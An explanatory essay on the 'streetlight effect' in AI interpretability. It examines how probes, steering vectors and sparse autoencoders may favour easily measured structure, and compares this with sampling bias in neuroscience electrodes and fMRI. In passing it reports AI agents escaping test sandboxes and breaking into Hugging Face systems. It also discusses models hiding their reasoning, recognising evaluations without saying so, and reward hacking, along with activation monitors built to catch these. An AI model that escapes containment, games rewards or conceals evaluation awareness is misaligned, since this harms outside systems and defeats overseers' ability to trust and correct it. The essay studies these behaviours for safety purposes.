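# Whether available tools steer interpretability toward easily measured phenomena

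## What the claim says and which tools it concerns

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it produces the next word. Anyone with full access to the model can read those numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder. Researchers mostly rely on a small set of tools for this: linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Some worry that, because of this reliance, researchers are learning a lot about whatever the tools detect easily and rather little about the internal processes that could make a model dangerous.

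This worry is usually called the streetlight effect, after a joke that goes back at least to the 1920s. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky has told the same story without the reproach, saying that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice. Both uses bear on interpretability, since a tool can give a skewed picture and still be the best tool anyone has.

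In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that neuroscience may suffer from a streetlight effect, in which a whole field concentrates on features that produce strong signals in neural activity and ignores others that matter just as much to behaviour. They add that the problem may get worse if the signals that are easiest to detect are also the simplest to interpret. Their evidence comes from artificial networks, so the warning is easy to extend to AI models, but whether it holds for current tools and models is an empirical question.

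### Three claims that can come apart

The streetlight complaint runs together a claim about instruments, a claim about people's choices and a claim about publication.

A tool has detection bias if it registers some kinds of structure more readily than others of equal importance. For example, a survey of the sky that records only stars above a certain apparent brightness catches intrinsically bright stars at great distances but dim ones only nearby, so a naive count exaggerates how bright stars typically are. Something similar can happen in the study of neural networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network that computed a simple and a complicated property of its inputs equally reliably, though the simple property accounted for over half of the variance in its internal activity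 and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. The paper notes that researchers often simplify a model's activity by keeping only the directions along which it varies most, and so can miss features with lower variance.

To demonstrate detection bias, an experimenter needs a system whose right answer is already known, such as a network with features that researchers planted on purpose. The planted features have to matter equally to the network's behaviour, because otherwise a tool that reports the stronger one is working correctly. The experimenter also needs a null baseline, which is the result the method gives where there is nothing to find. Without one, a tool that reports structure everywhere would look sensitive.

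Topic bias concerns researchers, who may choose questions because a tool can answer them. A study from 2000 found a similar bias in wild potato samples from Bolivia. Sixty per cent came from near towns or roads, compared with the 22 per cent expected from random sampling. The collectors could presumably recognise potatoes anywhere, so the bias came from where they searched. Showing topic bias in interpretability would likewise require comparing what people studied with an independent estimate of where the important questions lie. Interpretability has no agreed estimate of this kind, which makes topic bias harder to establish than detection bias.

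It would also have to rule out more mundane explanations. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved. Interpretability tools cannot be used on a model that nobody can run, so their absence from the report need not reflect neglect.

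Reporting bias enters after the work is done. Results that are easy to describe may be published more often than messy ones, and readers may believe them on thinner evidence. Testing the claim about publication requires comparing all the results a method produced with those its users chose to report. The claim about belief is harder to test. It would take something like an experiment in which readers judge pairs of findings that rest on equally good evidence and differ only in how easily they can be summarized in a sentence.

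A tool can have any of these biases without doing much harm. For it to steer the field harmfully, the computation it is said to miss must exist, the tool must under-detect it, and researchers must focus on what the tool detects. Any of these conditions can fail. Models may do most of what matters in simple ways, in which case a tool that favours simple structure is biased in the right direction. A complicated process may leave a simple trace that the tool detects anyway. Or researchers may know the blind spot well and work around it, as astronomers do when they correct their star counts.

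### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries. Researchers treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, which lets them talk about directions and lengths.

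A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The linear representation hypothesis states that features correspond to directions in activation space, with the strength of a feature given by the length along its direction. If that is right, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one feature and each s is its strength in this particular text. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all lean on this picture in one way or another.

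There is a serious argument that they rely on it for good reason. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the design of the transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models. Parts of a transformer pass information along by purely linear operations, including the last step, which converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. A linear readout of a feature computes a weighted sum w · x of the activation x. Two activations that give the same sum can differ only in directions at right angles to w, which the readout ignores. So any information the readout captures about the feature must lie in a part of the space that w fixes, regardless of the surrounding text.

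The theorem covers features that a linear readout can recover, because its definition of a feature that the model "communicates" includes that condition. It does not establish how much of a model's important processing meets the condition. In a separate experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same internal states reached about 20 per cent. The probe did succeed in some training runs, where the model settled on a circular arrangement of the numbers. They take these results as support for their view that linear readouts are what force linear structure. The results also show that a model can have the answer in a form a linear probe cannot read.

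Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than a layer has neurons (its individual computing units), so that features share neurons. This would explain why features are hard to pick out even if they are linear. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features can be represented as arrows 120 degrees apart, but a reading of one feature's strength then includes interference from the other two, at minus one half of their strength. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. If this is right, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and looking at neurons one by one will mislead. However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic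 evidence for superposition.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. The linear version computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and the function σ converts the result into a probability. The researcher collects activations from texts with the property and texts without it, then adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until the probe gives high probabilities for the first group and low ones for the second.

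Suppose activations had only two entries. Two French texts give (2, 1) and (4, 1), two English texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), and training produces w = (1, −1) and b = 0. For the activation (4, 1), the weighted sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the probe gives French a probability of 0.95. For (1, 2), the sum is −1 and the probability of French is 0.27.

A steering vector puts a direction to a different use, by adding it to the model's activations in order to change the model's behaviour. The commonest recipe takes a difference of means:

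v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added to the activation. With the same four texts, the French mean is (3, 1) and the English mean is (1, 3), so v = (2, −2). With α = 0.5, the English activation (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), which matches the activation of one of the French texts, and the probe's output rises from 0.27 to 0.73. In a real model, the researcher continues the computation from the altered activation and checks whether the output shifts into French.

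A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the property, while successful steering shows that pushing the activation along the direction has an effect. Both tools require somebody to name the property and gather examples of it in advance, so neither helps much with a process nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, appeal to researchers partly because they come without that requirement. An SAE is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first model's activations out of a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call the units latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the standard form when they applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. An encoder first works out how active each latent is:

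fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The list eᵢ and the number cᵢ belong to latent i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that most latents can stay off. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction that latent i contributes, b is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over a large body of text:

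L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The term ‖x − x̂‖² measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The other term penalises each active latent in proportion to how strongly it contributes, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Raising λ gives explanations with fewer latents but a less accurate reconstruction. The loss has no term for meaning, behaviour or safety. Researchers hope that latents trained on it will correspond to the model's own features.

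Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Nobody can inspect 34 million latents by hand, so the labelling has to be automatic. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a latent is most strongly active and ask a language model to describe briefly what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked the descriptions of four latents, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating examples per latent matched the proposed description. The examples with the strongest activations all matched well, but those with weaker activations matched less well, and the Golden Gate latent was faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

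Such scores measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They are much weaker evidence of whether the latent is active every time the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to quantify. The researchers chose the four latents because they had straightforward interpretations, said so, and analysed a random sample separately. This is good practice, but it also shows how reporting bias could arise without anyone misbehaving, if readers remember the bridge latent and forget the random sample.

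A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, trains one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Its training, too, rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

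### What counts as safety-relevant computation

Safety-relevant computation means the internal processing behind behaviour such as deception, pursuing hidden goals, or recognising that a situation is a test. Processing a topic that sounds dangerous does not necessarily involve it. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to security flaws in code, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy and making bioweapons. They warned against reading too much into these latents, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A latent that responds to a novel about a con man may play no part when the model misleads a user.

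The processing behind an actual deception may be hard to measure, partly because it may be rare. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A process that occurs on one token in a million would appear about ten times in such a sample, but one that occurs on one token in a hundred million would most likely not appear. Labelling a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly is possible only if such texts exist.

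The process may also be spread over many steps. The tools described above typically work on one activation at a time, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's systems acts over a long series of commands, and its plan may not be fully present at any single token. Writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues judged in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that most existing techniques struggle on the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

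Behaviour that depends on context is more awkward to study. Researchers usually collect activations during tests, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may not run the relevant process then. Reading the model's written reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites the fear that more reasoning will go unspoken as a reason to build monitors that inspect activations directly.

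Current tools can still detect some phenomena that are hard to measure, though. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Simple probes have also had successes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, identifies a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task, and presents probes that detect it in real time.

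## What electrodes found in the brain and what they missed

Neuroscientists encountered detection bias decades before anyone trained a language model, and they can now say fairly precisely what one of their main tools, the single metal electrode, missed. The electrode is a thin wire that picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to each other. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, write that it was the most widespread way of recording spikes in a living brain until roughly 2010.

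### How the search selects cells

An experimenter lowers the electrode slowly through the tissue, often listening to its signal through a loudspeaker, and stops when a cell fires vigorously. This procedure excludes many cells before the main experiment begins.

A spike weakens with distance, and an electrode can rarely detect one from more than about 50 micrometres away. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, give the usual detection threshold as three to five times the estimated background noise, so a cell with small spikes may go undetected even at close range. Cell size may matter too. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the monkey thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex, small "parvocellular" cells outnumber large "magnocellular" ones by about eight to one. Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024), in *More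 than expected*, found a ratio of only 1.5 to 1 among units with narrow spikes, and suggest that electrodes hit the larger cells more often.

The cell also has to fire while the electrode is nearby. If it fires at random moments, at an average rate of r spikes per second, and the experimenter pauses for T seconds, the chance of picking up at least one spike is

P = 1 − e^(−rT)

If an electrode pauses for two seconds near each cell, it will almost certainly detect a cell that averages 10 spikes per second, but it has only an 18 per cent chance of detecting one that averages a spike every ten seconds. Suppose nine in ten cells are slow and the rest are fast. The true average firing rate is then about 1.1 spikes per second, but the average among the detected cells is about 3.9.

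Experimenters' choices add to the bias. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* (2018) points out that they tend to look for stimuli that produce strong responses and to steer the electrode towards the most responsive cells. One electrode often picks up several neurons at once, so software has to sort the spikes by shape, and it needs tens of spikes from a cell to recognise that cell as separate. A neuron that fired only a handful of times therefore drops out of the data, even though the electrode detected it.

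### What the tungsten electrode made possible

This method also produced some of the most celebrated results in neuroscience. In the 1950s, researchers using glass pipettes struggled to keep a steady recording from a single cell in the cortex. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light* recounts how the neurophysiologist David Hubel solved the problem with a sturdier tool, a tungsten wire insulated except at the tip, which he sharpened to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

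David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used electrodes to record from the visual cortex of cats. For about a month they showed the cats spots of light and got little response. Then, as they slid a glass slide into the projector, a cell they had been recording for hours began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, a straight dark line, and only when the line lay within a narrow range of angles. Hubel and Wiesel went on to show that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines or edges of a particular orientation, and later won a Nobel Prize.

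Hubel and Wiesel had some luck with their equipment. By their own account, two competing groups had more elaborate devices for projecting lines, but one could project only horizontal lines and the other only vertical ones, so neither group could have found orientation tuning by chance. Hubel and Wiesel cut slits in cardboard and tilted the whole projector by hand.

Garrido Wainer (2022), in *Understanding the development and use of tools in neuroscience*, argues that existing ideas had determined what information was worth getting before Hubel built his electrode. One was the neuron doctrine, which treats single neurons as the brain's working units. Another was the receptive field, the part of the visual scene that affects a given cell. On this account, Hubel built the electrode to pursue a question the field already had, so the tool alone cannot explain the later concentration on single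 cells.

### The missing neurons

In 1968 the biomedical engineer David Robinson pointed out that an electrode moving through the brain should come close enough to detect about 200 cells, yet researchers were lucky to record from five, as Kelly Clancy recounts in Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015). Many colleagues attributed the difference to tissue damage or the anaesthetic. The gap persisted. Rey and colleagues expect about a hundred neurons within 50 micrometres of an electrode tip, but report that researchers generally identify fewer than ten.

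The expected number is based on how densely neurons are packed, which does not depend on whether they fire, so it is a useful check on the electrode. But a shortfall alone is not enough to identify the cause. Rey and colleagues list several possibilities: the electrode may damage the tissue around it, the body of the probe may block signals, many neurons may hardly ever fire, and the sorting software may fail to tell neurons apart.

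Researchers can test sorting software on simulated recordings, where the right answer is known. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira et al., 2012) reports a test in which three experts blindly sorted simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons. Their results were almost perfect with up to four neurons, the typical number in published work. With more, the number of neurons they identified levelled off at about eight, and they most often missed the neurons that fired least.

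Quiet cells and poor sorting can both contribute to the gap, but simulations cannot show how much of it each one explains in real tissue. In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016) still listed as open questions how many neurons contribute to the signal an electrode picks up and whether such recordings favour particular types of neuron.

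Newer silicon probes, which have many contacts along their length, have narrowed the gap. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (2021), Siegle and colleagues calculated that their yield in the mouse visual cortex, before they removed poor-quality recordings, implied a density of about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. The known density of excitatory neurons there is about 90,000 per cubic millimetre.

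Shoham and colleagues offered the boldest interpretation of the shortfall in 2006, comparing neurons that fire rarely, or only to very specific stimuli, to the dark matter that astronomers cannot observe directly. Levenstein and Okun credit them with the suggestion that over 90 per cent of neurons in the cortex are silent. The brain's energy use gives this some support. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Clancy reports an estimate from the brain's glucose consumption that the average human neuron must fire less than once per second. The cells that researchers typically record in human patients fire tens to hundreds of times per second. However, the brain's energy use only limits the average firing rate and cannot show how many cells are completely silent.

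### Recording from cells that do not fire

To count silent cells, researchers needed a way to find a neuron without waiting for it to spike. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter pushes a fine glass pipette forward until its tip touches a cell. The pipette's electrical resistance rises on contact, so the experimenter can detect the cell even if it is silent. Passing a small current through the pipette can then make a silent cell fire, which confirms that it is a working neuron.

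*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka et al., 2008) used this kind of recording in awake rats and found that a sound typically drove only about 5 per cent of neurons in the auditory cortex to a high firing rate. Most neurons fired slowly and a few fired very fast, so a search for vigorous spiking would have given a misleading picture of the typical cell.

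However, the same kind of recording did not confirm the 90 per cent figure in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a rodent's whiskers. Levenstein and Okun describe a set of juxtacellular recordings there in which only 14 of 106 cells, or 13 per cent, fired less than once every hundred seconds. Critics of the old electrodes were right about the direction of the bias, but the highest estimate of what the electrodes missed was far too high for this area.

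In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues (2016) recorded from the dentate gyrus, a region involved in spatial memory, while rats explored an open area or a raised circular track. Of 190 recordings, 163 came from silent cells. The true share was probably higher, because the experimenters often discarded silent cells even though their tool could register them.

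Diamantaki and colleagues also compared the branches of seven silent and six active neurons. Using only the shape of the branches, a simple classifier correctly identified 11 of the 13 cells as silent or active. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that silent cells may differ from active ones in more than their activity during the recording. If so, researchers who sample only active cells could be misled about a region's anatomy as well as its activity.

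The share of silent cells varies across the brain. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* (Ren, Bok and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from at least 10 to 20 per cent in sensory cortex up to 66 per cent in motor cortex. The share also depends on how long the recording lasts. A cell that fires once every hundred seconds on average will often stay silent through a one-minute recording, much as a rare latent in a sparse autoencoder can look dead in too small a sample of text. So a neuron that is silent in an experiment may still fire at other times. In *Silent Neurons* (2019), the blogger Neuroskeptic was unconvinced by a claim that the great majority of neurons never fire.

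Juxtacellular recording is difficult, especially in freely moving animals, and yields few cells, so it works best as a check on methods that record many cells at once. Neto and colleagues made such a check by steering a pipette and a silicon probe to the same spot in the cortex of anaesthetised rats. The pipette recorded exactly when one neuron fired, so they could see what trace, if any, each of its spikes left on the probe. In eleven animals, they recorded 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe. The neurons became hard to detect at around 50 micrometres from the probe.

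### Unfamiliar spikes in the monkey thalamus

A single electrode can also miss cells that fire normally but produce spikes with an unusual shape. Near a neuron's cell body, a spike usually appears as a sharp dip in voltage followed by a smaller rise, and experimenters often set their equipment to respond to the dip.

Sun and colleagues surveyed the thalamus of three monkeys, mostly with multi-channel electrodes, which they tried not to position for the best signal from any one cell. They recorded 303 units (sets of spikes that each appear to come from one neuron) and sorted them into seven classes by spike shape. Two of the classes, together 30 per cent of the units, had spikes whose main deflection went up instead of down. Among 48 units recorded with traditional single electrodes, 46 had the familiar downward shape.

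The upward spikes probably come from axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons. They followed the visual stimulus sooner than the ordinary spikes did, as expected if many came from fibres arriving from the eye. Researchers studying how cells in the thalamus respond may therefore have lost little by missing them, and may even have avoided some confusion. Denser probes have since detected unusually small spikes in several brain regions and four species, and *Ultra-high density electrodes improve detection, yield, and cell type specificity* also attributes these to axons, at least in the visual cortex.

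In the same survey, Sun and colleagues could not work out a receptive field for a quarter of the 303 units. The proportion was higher among the single-electrode units, at 44 per cent, even though that older method favours responsive cells and might be expected to miss such units. The stimulus also mattered a great deal. With fine-grained visual patterns, 30 per cent of units had no measurable receptive field, compared with only 9 per cent with coarse, high-contrast patterns. About two thirds of the units without a measurable receptive field still responded when the pattern appeared, so many of them may have fired too little for the analysis to work.

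The two kinds of electrode also differed in sharpness and electrical properties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of channels. Sun and colleagues admit that they also often searched for cells with equipment set to detect a dip, so upward spikes may be even more common than they found.

### Which questions gained and which waited

An experimenter who can keep recording from one responsive cell for hours has a good chance of finding out what it responds to. This greatly helped research on tuning, meaning how a cell's firing varies with some property of the stimulus. According to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli that researchers adjusted by hand to suit individual neurons, usually recording in one brain area at a time. The field lacked large surveys of cells that nobody had picked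 for their responses.

The Allen Institute in Seattle carried out such a survey with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons visible under a microscope. Its researchers showed mice simple patterns, photographs and film clips, and analysed nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, fewer than 10 per cent behaved as the textbook model predicts. Of the rest, about two thirds responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model allows, and a third did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment.

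Hubel and Wiesel were right that the cells they described exist. Saskia de Vries, who led the Allen study, said their work was no big mistake but concerned a small fraction of cells. Mice also see less sharply than cats and monkeys, so part of the difference may lie in the animals. In monkeys, the basic finding of orientation tuning has held up well. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* (2017) uses single-electrode data in which about 75 per cent of neurons in the relevant layers of the visual cortex were clearly tuned to orientation. Implanted arrays of electrodes, which nobody steers towards responsive cells, gave a consistent figure in the upper layers. The single-electrode bias towards responsive cells therefore made little difference to this figure, at least among cells that fire at all.

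Researchers took longer to find silent and nearly silent cells, some of which may be important. Rey and colleagues describe human neurons with hardly any background activity that respond very selectively to particular stimuli and appear to help form memories. Experimenters will probably miss such a neuron unless they happen to show the right stimulus. According to NYU Langone, New York University researchers studying rodents found that cells among the least active during a task may be the most important for doing it correctly.

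Overlooking silent cells can also lead to wrong conclusions about the active ones. Ren and colleagues simulated a neuron that received input from a population of cells, and tried to recover the strength of each connection from the spikes alone. When every cell was active, the recovered strengths matched the true ones almost perfectly. When 66 per cent of the cells were silent, the correlation fell to 0.44, and the algorithm also misjudged the connections of many active cells. Briefly stimulating a quarter of the population raised the correlation to 0.97. The simulation suggests that researchers could reduce such errors by stimulating cells as well as recording from them.

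Researchers were late to study populations of neurons for a different reason. If neurons represent something through a pattern across many cells, recording them one by one on different days cannot show how they vary together from moment to moment. Choosing cells more carefully would not have fixed this, because researchers needed to record many neurons at once. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that the number they can record simultaneously has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* describes how researchers, once they could record hundreds or thousands, began to argue about how many are enough to understand a network.

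A single electrode can easily record a neuron with mixed responses, meaning one whose firing depends on several things at once, such as what an animal sees and how it is moving. But the neuron may look unreliable to an experimenter who varies only one of them. Whether it appears in the published data depends on the stimuli and the experimenter's patience.

### Neglect on record and neglect inferred later

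There is direct evidence from the time for some of this neglect. Robinson published the discrepancy in 1968, and many researchers explained it away. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* (2023) reports that explanations based on damage and blocked signals have dominated research on brain implants, although a quiet brain is a plausible alternative explanation. Diamantaki and colleagues also reported that they had discarded silent cells in the dentate gyrus.

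Still, it was reasonable to suspect tissue damage. Damage remained a plausible cause in 2015, and the tests on simulated recordings showed that sorting can lose neurons even when they fire, so silence may not account for the whole gap. Recordings from the old electrodes also contained some evidence of the problem. As Levenstein and Okun observe, the need to search for active cells among hundreds of neighbours implied that such cells were uncommon. In the dentate gyrus, ordinary electrodes had indicated that only a small minority of cells were active before juxtacellular recording confirmed it. By 2004, the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen was giving talks that listed five problems with the standard view of the visual cortex, starting with biased sampling and biased stimuli.

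Other claims of neglect rest on hindsight. Sun and colleagues think earlier studies may have overlooked upward spikes because of how experimenters searched. This is plausible, but they did not count how many such spikes earlier researchers saw and ignored. The claim that neuroscience would have turned to population codes sooner if the tungsten electrode had been less successful is even harder to show, because researchers in the 1960s had no practical way to record hundreds of neurons at once, and the theory that focused on individual neurons was older than the electrode.

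## Brain imaging, and whether tools lead neuroscience

Electrodes have to go into the brain, which rules them out for most research on people. Researchers studying the living human brain rely heavily on functional MRI (fMRI), which works from outside the skull and covers the whole brain at once. fMRI does not detect individual neurons, so it does not favour neurons that fire vigorously over quiet ones the way electrodes do.

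### What a scan measures

fMRI measures a change in the blood. When neurons in some part of the brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more blood to them. As *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* explains, blood flow rises by more than oxygen consumption does. The blood there ends up with less oxygen-depleted haemoglobin than before, and the scanner registers a stronger signal. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent".

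Blood vessels react slowly and supply many cells at once. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the signal peaks about four to five seconds after a stimulus, and studies typically divide the brain into voxels (three-dimensional pixels) several millimetres across. At the density of excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex, about 90,000 per cubic millimetre, a voxel 3 millimetres wide (27 cubic millimetres) would hold about 2.4 million of them. Human cortex is less dense, but a voxel of that size still contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, each able to fire a spike in about a thousandth of a second.

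This resolution is often good enough to show where activity occurs. If people read words in one condition and look at meaningless shapes in another, comparing the scans shows which regions receive more oxygenated blood during reading. It is much harder to work out how those regions recognise a word. If half the neurons in a voxel respond to lines that tilt left and the other half to lines that tilt right, changing the tilt changes which half is active, but the voxel's total signal stays about the same. Similarly, if one group of neurons passes a result to another within a tenth of a second, the scan shows a single slow rise.

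Even locating brain activity depends on the link between blood oxygenation and neural activity, which is looser than the coloured maps suggest. The BOLD signal follows the input that neurons receive more closely than the spikes they send out, and *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* describes experiments in which spiking was suppressed without a matching change in the signal. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports that glucose use rose during a demanding task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed flat or fell. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch with oxygen use as well. A fall in a region's BOLD signal may therefore accompany an increase in its activity.

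### From brain activity back to thought

Showing people frightened faces reliably activates the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala doesn't by itself show that someone is afraid. Inferring a mental process from a region's activity is called reverse inference, and the psychologist Russell Poldrack published an influential critique of it in 2006.

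Bayes' theorem shows what is missing from such an inference:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

An ordinary experiment estimates P(activity | process), the chance that a region is active when the process occurs. Inferring the process from the activity also depends on how often the region is active when the process does not occur. Suppose a region is active in 90 per cent of tasks that involve fear and 45 per cent of tasks that do not, and that one task in five involves fear. When the region is active, the probability that the task involves fear is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or one in three, even though the region responds strongly to fear.

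This mistake appears in a large literature on the anterior cingulate cortex. Early work showed that the region responds to conflict between competing responses, and many papers then took its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, researchers later found that physical or mental effort also activates the region without conflict. The same paper argues that some scientists overreacted to Poldrack by rejecting reverse inference altogether. If a region were active in only 2 per cent of tasks without fear, the probability in the example above would rise to 92 per cent.

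Researchers responded by estimating the missing number. Projects such as NeuroSynth pool results from many experiments to see how selectively each region responds, and *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* tests whether a program trained on such data can identify mental processes in studies it has not seen. Others avoid the problem by using scans to compare theories. For example, if two theories disagree about whether people solve two kinds of puzzle with the same mental process or different ones, different patterns of brain activity favour different processes. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* calls this forward inference and concedes that many different results would support two processes, while support for a single process has to come from finding no difference.

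### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that an analysis common at the time found voxels in the fish with signals significantly related to the task.

The cause was the number of tests. A brain scan contains thousands of voxels, and the analysis tests each of them separately. If N independent tests each have a probability p of a false alarm, then

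expected false alarms = N × p
probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A researcher who tests 10,000 voxels at a strict-looking threshold of p = 0.001 should still expect ten false alarms. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, so false alarms tend to cluster, which makes them look more like real activity. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.000005, which also discards weak but real effects. A less strict method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study reports.

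Correcting for the number of tests is now standard practice, but that alone did not make brain imaging reliable. A 2016 study found that widely used procedures still produced too many false positives, and a 2020 study found that research groups given the same data and question reached different results.

The salmon served as a null baseline, and Bennett and colleagues' analysis found activity where there was none. This is in one sense the reverse of a streetlight effect, which leaves real phenomena unfound. The two problems can reinforce each other, however. Unlike the salmon result, a false positive in a well-studied region of a living brain comes with a ready explanation, because a researcher can look up what the region is supposed to do.

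### Two recordings of the same kind of cell

Calcium imaging can be compared more directly with the electrode, since both record single neurons. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. *From Neurons to Cognition* describes how they follow the glow through a microscope. Every neuron that carries the protein is visible, so researchers can count silent neurons too. But the glow fades slowly and exaggerates bursts. Four spikes in quick succession can produce a far brighter flash than four spread over two seconds, and single spikes often go undetected.

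The Allen Institute used this method in its survey of visual neurons in mice, which found that most of the neurons did not fit the textbook model. Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons from that project with 11,030 that they had recorded with silicon probes, using the same visual stimuli and nearly identical equipment. The two sets of results agreed well on what neurons preferred, such as the direction of a moving pattern, but differed on how many neurons responded. In the imaging data, about 10 per cent of neurons responded reliably to all four types of stimulus, and the largest group responded reliably to none. In the probe data, about 40 per cent responded reliably to all four, and every neuron responded reliably to at least one.

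A laboratory with only one of these data sets could have come away with a very different view of the visual cortex. But when Siegle and colleagues raised the threshold for a reliable response in the probe data from 25 to 40 per cent of trials, the mix of neurons looked much like the one from imaging.

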